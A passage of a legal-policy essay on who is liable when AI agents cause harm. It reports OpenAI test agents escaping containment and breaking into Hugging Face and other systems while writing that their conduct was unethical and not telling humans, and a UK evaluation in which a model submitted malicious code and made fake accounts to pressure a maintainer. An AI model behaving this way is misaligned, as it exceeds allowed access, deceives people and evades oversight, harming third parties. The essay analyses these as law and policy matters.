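OpenAI also can't use the reasoning that helped Perplexity against Amazon. The Ninth Circuit thought that the user of a shopping agent, not its maker, was accessing Amazon's computers. Here OpenAI was both the maker and the user. A state court doesn't have to follow that ruling, though, and Perplexity's users had at least asked their agent to visit Amazon.

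Hacking laws are hard to apply here because they usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and no human decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the same problem in Britain, where the basic hacking offence requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. The firm asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should itself be an offence.

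Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power after the attack. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on whether a machine escaped on its own or an engineer set up the closed environment badly. That may be true morally, but the difference matters less legally, because OpenAI chose to run hacking agents without safeguards either way. A court would still have to ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain and monitor them.

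### Did OpenAI act "knowingly"?

LASST sued on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks another statute. LASST alleges a violation of the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing something else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced harmful code.

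The part about causing access helps LASST, because a company can cause a break-in without carrying it out. The word "knowingly" is the obstacle for LASST. Under California's penal code, a person acts knowingly if they are aware of the relevant facts, even if they don't realise that the act is illegal. So OpenAI might have a defence if it didn't know what its agents were doing.

According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves knew and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

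Some evidence supports the first answer. METR found that some agents had described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written that and carried on, a court could probably attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. But an agent isn't an employee, and no settled rule treats what it writes as something OpenAI knew. The notes may be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI could have read, although the agents, according to METR, made no attempt to tell a human.

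LASST also relies on section 1714.46, which bars defendants in California from blaming an AI's autonomy. It argues that OpenAI, as both developer and deployer, is exactly the kind of defendant the section was written for. The section will probably help LASST less than it hopes. LASST still has to prove knowledge, and OpenAI can dispute that without blaming its agents, by saying that none of its staff knew about the attack. The section also applies to AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

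Willful blindness is the better argument. American courts usually require that the defendant thought a fact was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is therefore the most important event in the case. If the staff involved understood that agents had escaped through the compromised tool, and restarted the tests without checking where those agents had been, a judge might well find willful blindness. If they sincerely believed they had closed the gap, they were careless at most, and carelessness isn't enough under this statute. Knowing that agents can reach the internet is also different from knowing that they are breaking into other companies' computers.

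Internal messages from the first week of July would probably show what OpenAI knew better than any theory about machine minds could. To get them, LASST must first defeat a motion by OpenAI to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the allegations are true when deciding that motion, so a win for LASST at that stage would prove little about what OpenAI knew.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the attack "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

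### Can an advocacy group bring the case?

Hugging Face could sue for damages directly under the computer-crime statute, which gives that right to a computer's owner who suffers a loss. It hasn't done so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there are "structural reasons" for this, and The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* notes that the two companies had spent the previous fortnight praising each other. Companies in this industry depend on one another's models, customers and goodwill, so the company best placed to sue may often prefer not to.

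LASST owned none of the computers, so it brought its claim through the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can use that law only if it has lost money or property. LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time to the incident, according to Bot Mutiny. Employees put other projects aside to explain the attack to officials, advocacy groups and the public, and gave three briefings.

This can be enough in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering one of the insurer's policies. The court did not count time spent on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can reply that explaining AI incidents to regulators is ordinary work for an AI safety group, so the attack did not divert the group's staff from their usual work. Federal courts have become stricter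 about such claims since a US Supreme Court decision in 2024, but California's courts apply their own rules.

Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks only for an injunction and its legal fees. Part of the injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. This wording has the same problem as the claim. If agents escaped again and OpenAI again found out from the victim, the company could say it hadn't knowingly caused the access and so hadn't disobeyed the court. LASST also asks for a ban on unfair business practices, which would be vague. An order to take specific precautions, such as having someone on duty who can stop a test at any hour, would be much easier to enforce, though a judge would need expert help to write it.

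After the incident, OpenAI and other technology leaders published a letter urging organisations to prioritise cyber defence. LASST also argues that it is unfair for a company to run dangerous tests and then leave everyone else to pay for protection, an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge of the attack. Calabresi would probably have agreed, since one developer can secure its test environment far more cheaply than every website can prepare for an attack by hundreds of agents.

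### California's suit

The state's lawsuit of 16 November avoids most of these difficulties. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. His case is about decisions people made before the attack, so what the agents or anyone at OpenAI knew on 10 July matters much less.

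According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other incidents, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

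The number is alarming, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI could foresee the July attack. Proving that requires knowing how many of the 80 incidents the company had noticed by then. Bonta himself says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. An escape in May that OpenAI discovered in August is evidence of poor monitoring, but OpenAI couldn't have taken it as a warning in July. The compromised tool that OpenAI switched off on 5 July is better evidence, because the company evidently knew about it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape. The difference between ignoring a sign and missing it could decide LASST's case, while the state can probably make its case with either.

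Bonta's first legal ground is public nuisance, an unreasonable and substantial interference with a right that many people share, such as the use of a river. The state doesn't need to show that OpenAI injured anybody or damaged any property, so the usual rule against claims for purely financial loss doesn't bar this one. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

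But lead paint was on the walls of many homes, whereas OpenAI's agents entered the systems of particular organisations. OpenAI could argue that these are private wrongs, which the organisations can pursue themselves. Bonta answers that the tests threaten anything connected to the internet, including power grids and hospitals. Judges differ on how broadly to apply nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the sale of opioids, partly because it could see no limit to the resulting liability.

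The second ground, unfair competition, seems safer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its tests under strict control with constant oversight. He doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on these assurances or lost money. OpenAI might object that the constitution protects its statements as part of a public debate about AI safety. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection. Statements about how a company tests its models are fairly similar.

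The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation:

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents that joined the July attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Misled users, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

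The last number of users is invented, but a court has counted violations this way. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, counting each piece of misleading marketing material for surgical mesh separately. The first two amounts would be small for OpenAI, so the injunction or the surrender of profits might matter more.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company also said that it takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. Saying that every major lab has identified the problem could hurt OpenAI in court, because it implies that OpenAI knew of the problem, which supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. It may also help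 OpenAI argue that other careful companies were doing no better, although that would not rule out carelessness across the whole industry.

Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been constructive. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a small business whose employee records the agents had copied would be unlikely to learn more by asking the company.

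### When somebody else runs the test

OpenAI tested its own models, but developers also give models to outside evaluators. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

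If the code had got through and damaged the maintainer's computer, he could have sued the British government for the institute's negligence, and perhaps Anthropic as well. The claim against the institute looks stronger. An evaluator has a good reason to turn safeguards off, to learn what the model can do without them. But outsiders then need some other protection, and the evaluator decides whether the test can reach the internet. The institute could have let the model attack a copy of the project instead.

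Anthropic's share of the responsibility would depend on what it knew and what it told the institute. A developer that has seen a model invent fake accounts in its own tests should warn an evaluator, and can refuse access unless the evaluator isolates the model properly. If Anthropic had no such warning signs, it is hard to say what more it should have done for this test.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. So an evaluator can't rely on an instruction to keep strangers safe. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests developers can reduce the tendency. But these models also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear in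 real use.

Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said that a company that uses someone else's model for security testing "will be fully liable if something goes wrong", and that suing the vendor afterwards rarely works because its disclaimers usually hold. This is a good prediction for disputes between the tester and the vendor, but the disclaimers don't stop an outsider from suing a careless vendor.

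Holding evaluators fully liable could also discourage useful tests. A government can pay for an accident, but a single large claim might bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator. To avoid that risk, the nonprofit might test only models with their safeguards on. It seems fairer to hold evaluators responsible for isolating and monitoring the model, and the developer responsible for any dangerous tendency it concealed.

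### Investigations and warnings

Regulators have acted faster than the courts. On 4 August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency. The letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), criticises the company for failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure and isolated. Alabama's attorney general (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, and California served one in late September. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September, it asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight, a much more sweeping request than any LASST made.

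By 30 September the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. To call a practice unfair, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. The injury doesn't have to be intentional, but it does have to be to consumers, and a break-in at an AI company fits that requirement less neatly than a misleading statement to ChatGPT's users would.

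The White House has also instructed AI developers to report such incidents and repair the harm. This instruction doesn't by itself entitle a victim to compensation, but it could affect a later lawsuit, because a developer that received it and then hid an escape would have trouble arguing that it had been careful.

Anthropic has told investors that the law on liability for AI agents' actions is unsettled. It also warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves if shareholders later complain that they weren't told of a risk, so they tend to list every risk they can think of. An insurer deciding what to charge a developer to cover liability for its agents' actions has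 two complaints and a few subpoenas to go on, but no court judgment.

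## Should providers be liable even when they took reasonable care?

The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms third parties. Without it, a provider that took reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so it has no financial reason to limit how widely it uses a risky agent. The case is weaker when customers lose money, because contracts and consumer law can deal with many of those losses. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the pending bills on liability for agents. Most of them would do little to help a customer when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, or a shop when a thief hijacks its agent.

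### Taking more care or doing less

Steven Shavell set out the standard argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A company can reduce accidents by taking more care during a risky activity or by doing the activity less often. Negligence law mostly controls the level of care, because courts ask whether a driver drove carefully but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident it causes, so it also has to consider whether the activity is worth the risk.

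The careful vendor described earlier has an agent that still has a 0.3% yearly chance of causing a serious accident in each of 1,000 shops. At €90,000 per accident, the expected harm is €270 per shop per year. Suppose letting the agent answer safety complaints earns the vendor an extra €800 a year from each of the 600 large shops, but only €150 from each of the 400 small ones.

| | Negligence: all 1,000 shops | Strict liability: 600 large shops |
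|---|---|---|
| Vendor's profit before any compensation | €540,000 | €480,000 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | €270,000 | €162,000 |
| Profit minus harm | €270,000 | €318,000 |

Under negligence, the vendor offers the feature to everyone, because each small shop earns it €150 and costs it nothing. Under strict liability, the vendor would lose €120 on each small shop, so it would switch the feature off for them and leave the complaints to staff. Society would gain €48,000 a year, provided the staff don't make similar mistakes.

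A court could in theory reach the same result under negligence by asking whether the vendor should have sold the feature to small shops at all. But it would need to know the profits and benefits for each group, so courts rarely try. Strict liability also gives vendors a reason to take precautions that no judge would think of requiring, and a vendor usually knows more about its agent's weaknesses than a judge does.

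Shavell treats customers differently from strangers. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a riskier one, which gives the seller a reason to reduce those risks even without liability. The neighbour under the wardrobe wasn't a customer and couldn't influence the provider in this way. The furniture shop could have chosen another vendor, but a shop that can't judge how easily an agent is hijacked won't ask for the right discount.

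The argument also suggests that whoever decides how much of the risky activity takes place should be liable. The vendor decides how many shops get the feature, and each shop decides which complaints the agent answers. A model developer decides whether to run hundreds of agents in a hacking test, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Harm that no company could pay for

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the economic reasoning, which is that liability can't make a company take full account of a harm that would bankrupt it, because the company can never pay more than it owns.

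Suppose a developer is worth €50 billion, and releasing its new model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing €1,000 billion. The expected harm is €1 billion. But the developer would pay at most €50 billion, so its expected liability is only €50 million, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

Weil's solution is to collect the missing money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Courts normally use them to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either, when a smaller accident shows that the developer ran the risk of a much larger one. The right amount is

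D = P × (L − W) ÷ q

where P is the probability of the catastrophe, L its cost, W what the developer can pay, and q the probability of the smaller accident. If q is 10%, the punitive damages come to €9.5 billion. The developer can pay that, and its total expected liability is then about €1 billion, as it should be.

The formula depends on an estimate of P, and nobody has a reliable one for a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert puts P at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award could be €9.5 billion or €95 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident caused €1 million of damage, Weil's €9.5 billion award would be 9,500 times the compensation. The court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct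 could have caused, which helps him, but he would be asking judges to go much further than they have.

### Objections and replies

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two bills from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, would set back American AI and the economy. Several of his Republican colleagues raised similar worries at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, stressing the danger of falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues, by contrast, that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

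In the example above, strict liability removes only the sales that do more harm than good, which is a fair reply to Reason. But this holds only if the vendor's profit equals the whole benefit. Suppose faster answers are worth another €200 a year to each small shop's customers, who pay the vendor nothing. The feature then brings €350 of benefit and €270 of harm, but strict liability still makes the vendor withdraw it. Ramakrishnan made the same point in favour of negligence, and it matters most for general-purpose models, which many people use for free.

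Critics also fear endless lawsuits over errors that nobody can prevent. Strict liability for every bad answer would be unworkable, because customers could sue over any recommendation they disliked. But lawmakers can limit the kinds of harm that count. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm asked for strict liability only for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to an AI cyberattack. Strict liability would also make each lawsuit simpler, since the parties wouldn't have to argue about what a careful company would have done. They would still argue about causation, such as whether the harm would have happened without the agent's error.

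Strict liability for the vendor could also make the businesses that deploy its agents careless, unless the vendor can recover a share of the loss from them. It can do so only if those businesses can pay and no contract or statute protects them.

Open-weight developers have a better objection, because they can't monitor or recall their models after release, or charge for the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would still hold them strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The argument for this is that publishing the weights is itself the risky activity, and only the developer can decide against it. That is persuasive for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Strict liability seems excessive for ordinary harm, because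 almost all the benefits of a free model go to people other than its developer. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, have told policymakers that open models strengthen defence and transparency.

Small companies raise a problem that is easy to overlook, because strict liability can make them less careful than negligence would. Suppose one malicious email could cost a vendor's customers €3.6 million, and a €20,000 precaution would cut the yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution saves €36,000 and is worth taking. But the vendor owns only €1.5 million:

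- Under strict liability, it expects to pay €30,000 a year without the precaution. With it, the vendor pays €15,000 in expected compensation plus €20,000 for the precaution itself, so it does nothing.
- Under negligence, taking the precaution removes its liability altogether. It spends €20,000 to avoid €30,000.

### Other ways to deal with the risk

Lawmakers could instead keep negligence but make its standards clearer. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology one year to write guidelines on monitoring agents and keeping tamper-proof logs. Courts could use such guidelines much as they use industry practice. If a guideline limited refunds to the original payment card, the shop whose agent sent 500 refunds to a thief would have a much easier case against its vendor. The 200 customers who wrongly received vouchers would gain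 less, since they already have a claim against the shop without proving carelessness. Even with clearer standards, victims would still bear the losses from accidents that careful companies cause.

A safe harbour goes further and protects companies that meet a standard. In what Haykel calls the "carrot", companies get immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This lets a company be open about its failures without handing evidence to plaintiffs. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill about agents that shop for consumers, has a milder version. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a certified provider would be presumed to meet the bill's duties of care and loyalty, but an opponent could rebut that presumption. The bill doesn't settle who pays if an agent makes a mistake or someone hijacks it.

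A rebuttable presumption that a certified vendor took reasonable care seems much better than immunity. Suppose an auditor certifies a vendor in March, the vendor learns of a new malicious email in June and does nothing, and in July the email causes the vendor's agent to empty a shop's account. Immunity would still protect the vendor, but the shop could rebut a presumption by proving what the vendor knew.

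Compulsory insurance would address the problem of small companies. American nuclear plants must each carry roughly $500 million of private cover and share larger losses with the other plants. If the vendor above had to insure the full €3.6 million, a fair premium would be €72,000 without the precaution and €36,000 with it. The precaution costs €20,000, so the vendor would take it and save €16,000. But the insurer must be able to check that the precaution is in place, and insurers still have little data on agents. A mandate could also shut out new vendors that no insurer will cover. Insurance would help the shop that lost €90,000 to the thief if the policy covered manipulation of an agent. It would probably not pay the refused refunds, because insurers generally don't reimburse a company for money it had no right to keep.

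Haykel's third approach, the "net", is a fund that compensates victims regardless of who was at fault. The United States does this for some vaccine injuries and finances the fund with a small tax on each dose. Victims can be paid much faster than through a lawsuit. However, a flat tax gives a careless vendor no reason to improve, so vendors with worse accident records would have to pay more. Such a fund works better for injuries that a doctor can confirm than for disputes over whether somebody was owed €120.

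Developers could also follow the proposal in *Law-Following AI* and build agents that refuse seriously unlawful orders even from their owners, as a decent employee would. This might be the best remedy for the refused refunds, because the customers were clearly entitled to them and the agent only had to put that right above its instruction to keep refunds low. It would help less against the hijacking, because the agent mistakenly treated 500 chairs as recalled by the manufacturer, and a real recall would have made the refunds lawful. An agent that followed data protection law might at least have refused to send 500 addresses to a stranger. The law is also often unclear or differs between countries. And when the training fails, somebody still has to pay for the harm.

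### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and the former White House adviser David Sacks takes a similar view, according to Stanciuc. AI executives also signed safety commitments at the White House that month. Roll Call reports that Trump called them "morally binding", but an injured person cannot enforce a moral commitment.

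Bessent does not say which creator he means. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's position to lead to conflicts over who pays. That position is also hard to reconcile with a federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes as "light-touch". Under that framework, developers would not be held responsible for a third party's misuse of their tools, and Congress would avoid creating open-ended liability. The framework would be hard to apply to the thief's email, which was misuse by a third party but worked only because the payment controls were poor.

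Ohm partly agrees with the administration. He told the September hearing that state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil claims, and he praised the common law as flexible. But he also wanted strict liability, and he wanted consumers to be able to sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking statute when an agent attacks a computer. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, had earlier warned senators that existing law would not do enough to deter criminal misuse of AI and might leave victims uncompensated. Weil's warning about agents doing things that would be crimes if a person did them concerns the same gap in existing law.

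The administration is right that courts can apply negligence law to agents without waiting for Congress. They can't remove the federal hacking statute's requirement that a person act "intentionally". Courts could relax the rule against claims for purely financial loss, but they have had good reasons not to. Legislation is needed more for these two gaps than for ordinary accidents.

### Four proposals compared

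Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), both operators and developers could face criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

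Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. Unlike the EU's new product liability rules, it counts purely financial loss as harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill is a model for state legislatures.

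| Proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Damage or loss from hacking | Operators: recklessness. Developers: no reasonable safeguards, although they knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm their agents cause | Liable even if they took reasonable care |
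| AI LEAD Act | Developers, including anyone who designs or owns the AI system. Deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse it, or whose developer can't be made to pay | Injury, property damage, severe distress, financial and reputational loss | Negligence, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability |

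The Hawley-Murphy bill became stricter for developers as it took shape. Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he outlined it on 29 September, according to Roll Call, but the bill's later wording, "should have known", describes negligence. That standard is sensible for compensation but harsh for criminal punishment, particularly as Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

The AI LEAD Act's strict liability applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". However, the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, so the developer is not liable for every accident. Durbin and Hawley stress in their official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, that the bill doesn't prescribe particular safety steps. The bill is surprisingly lenient toward businesses that deploy agents. A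 business that uses an agent as the developer intended is not liable under the bill, even if it is careless, and a court must dismiss it from the case if the developer is present and solvent. The business could still be liable under state law, unless that liability conflicted with the bill.

In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute justifies its bill by comparing the development of powerful models to blasting and storing explosives, which have long carried strict liability. The bill covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that each state could change. A developer that reached the same capability while staying below the threshold would not be covered. Businesses that deploy the models are exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost of liability to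 them.

The thresholds count all the deaths or injuries that one developer's models cause in a year, so everyday accidents can add up to meet them. At three serious accidents a year per 1,000 businesses, a model used in about 167,000 businesses would injure 500 people. The neighbour might then have a strict liability claim against the developer, but he would first have to find out that its models had injured enough other people that year.

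A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would instead treat powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. This bill doesn't require a catastrophe, so it would be more useful to the neighbour.

### The refused refunds and the hijacked agent

Suppose that both of the shop's incidents had happened in the United States, with the same amounts of money, and that the shop's returns policy entitled the refused customers to refunds.

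The Hawley-Murphy bill wouldn't help in either case, because it deals with agents that hack other people. The first case involves a refused refund, which isn't hacking. In the second, the thief manipulated the agent, but the agent used access the shop had given it and didn't break into anyone's computer.

If the CLAIM Act's definition of harm includes lost money, the 200 refused customers could sue a developer without proving carelessness. But the vendor told the agent to close every complaint, and the model's developer may have done nothing wrong, so Congress would have to decide whether a vendor counts as a developer. The same applies to the 500 people whose addresses leaked. The shop is the vendor's customer, so a law designed for third parties may not cover its €90,000.

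The AI LEAD Act clearly treats the vendor as a developer. The customers who were refused refunds could argue that a careful vendor would have sent refusals to an employee. They could also sue together, which matters when each has lost only €120. They would have more trouble with strict liability, because a court might not call an agent "unreasonably dangerous" for refusing refunds too readily. The people whose addresses leaked would need to show financial loss or severe distress.

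The bill may not give a company such as the shop a claim of its own. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Another section might help the shop more. It would prevent developers from unreasonably limiting their liability, including some liability under state law, in contracts with deployers. If a court struck down the vendor's €24,000 cap on that basis, the shop could recover the other €66,000.

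The institute's catastrophe bill would apply in either case only if the losses were enormous. An email that emptied the accounts of thousands of shops might cost them more than $1 billion, but stolen money may not count as "damage to property".

### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any new law also needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

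The Hawley-Murphy bill probably has the best chance of passing of the three federal proposals. It has a sponsor from each party and covers a narrow, well-publicised problem. An administration that says creators should be liable would also find it awkward to oppose. It was slightly unclear in October whether the bill had been introduced, because Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced, whereas LaCasse wrote of plans to introduce it. The criminal penalties are the part most likely to change.

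Trahan will be in the majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so her draft could well get a hearing. Winning Trump's approval will be harder, because holding providers liable despite reasonable care is close to the open-ended liability that the light-touch framework warns against. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks the day Trahan released her draft, and the two plans would have to be reconciled.

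The AI LEAD Act will lose its lead sponsor when Durbin retires from the Senate in January, though Hawley could reintroduce it with another Democrat. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) identifies as a possible breach of due process. Its supporters could easily concede that clause.

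A single state legislature could enact the institute's model bill, but Congress could override it. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, also combined a duty to prevent foreseeable harm with limits on state rules. However, it would let states protect people more strongly than the federal law does, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The most plausible bargain between the new majority and the White House is a federal duty of care in exchange for fewer state laws. Whether a state could still impose strict liability would then depend on the wording of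 the exception for state law.
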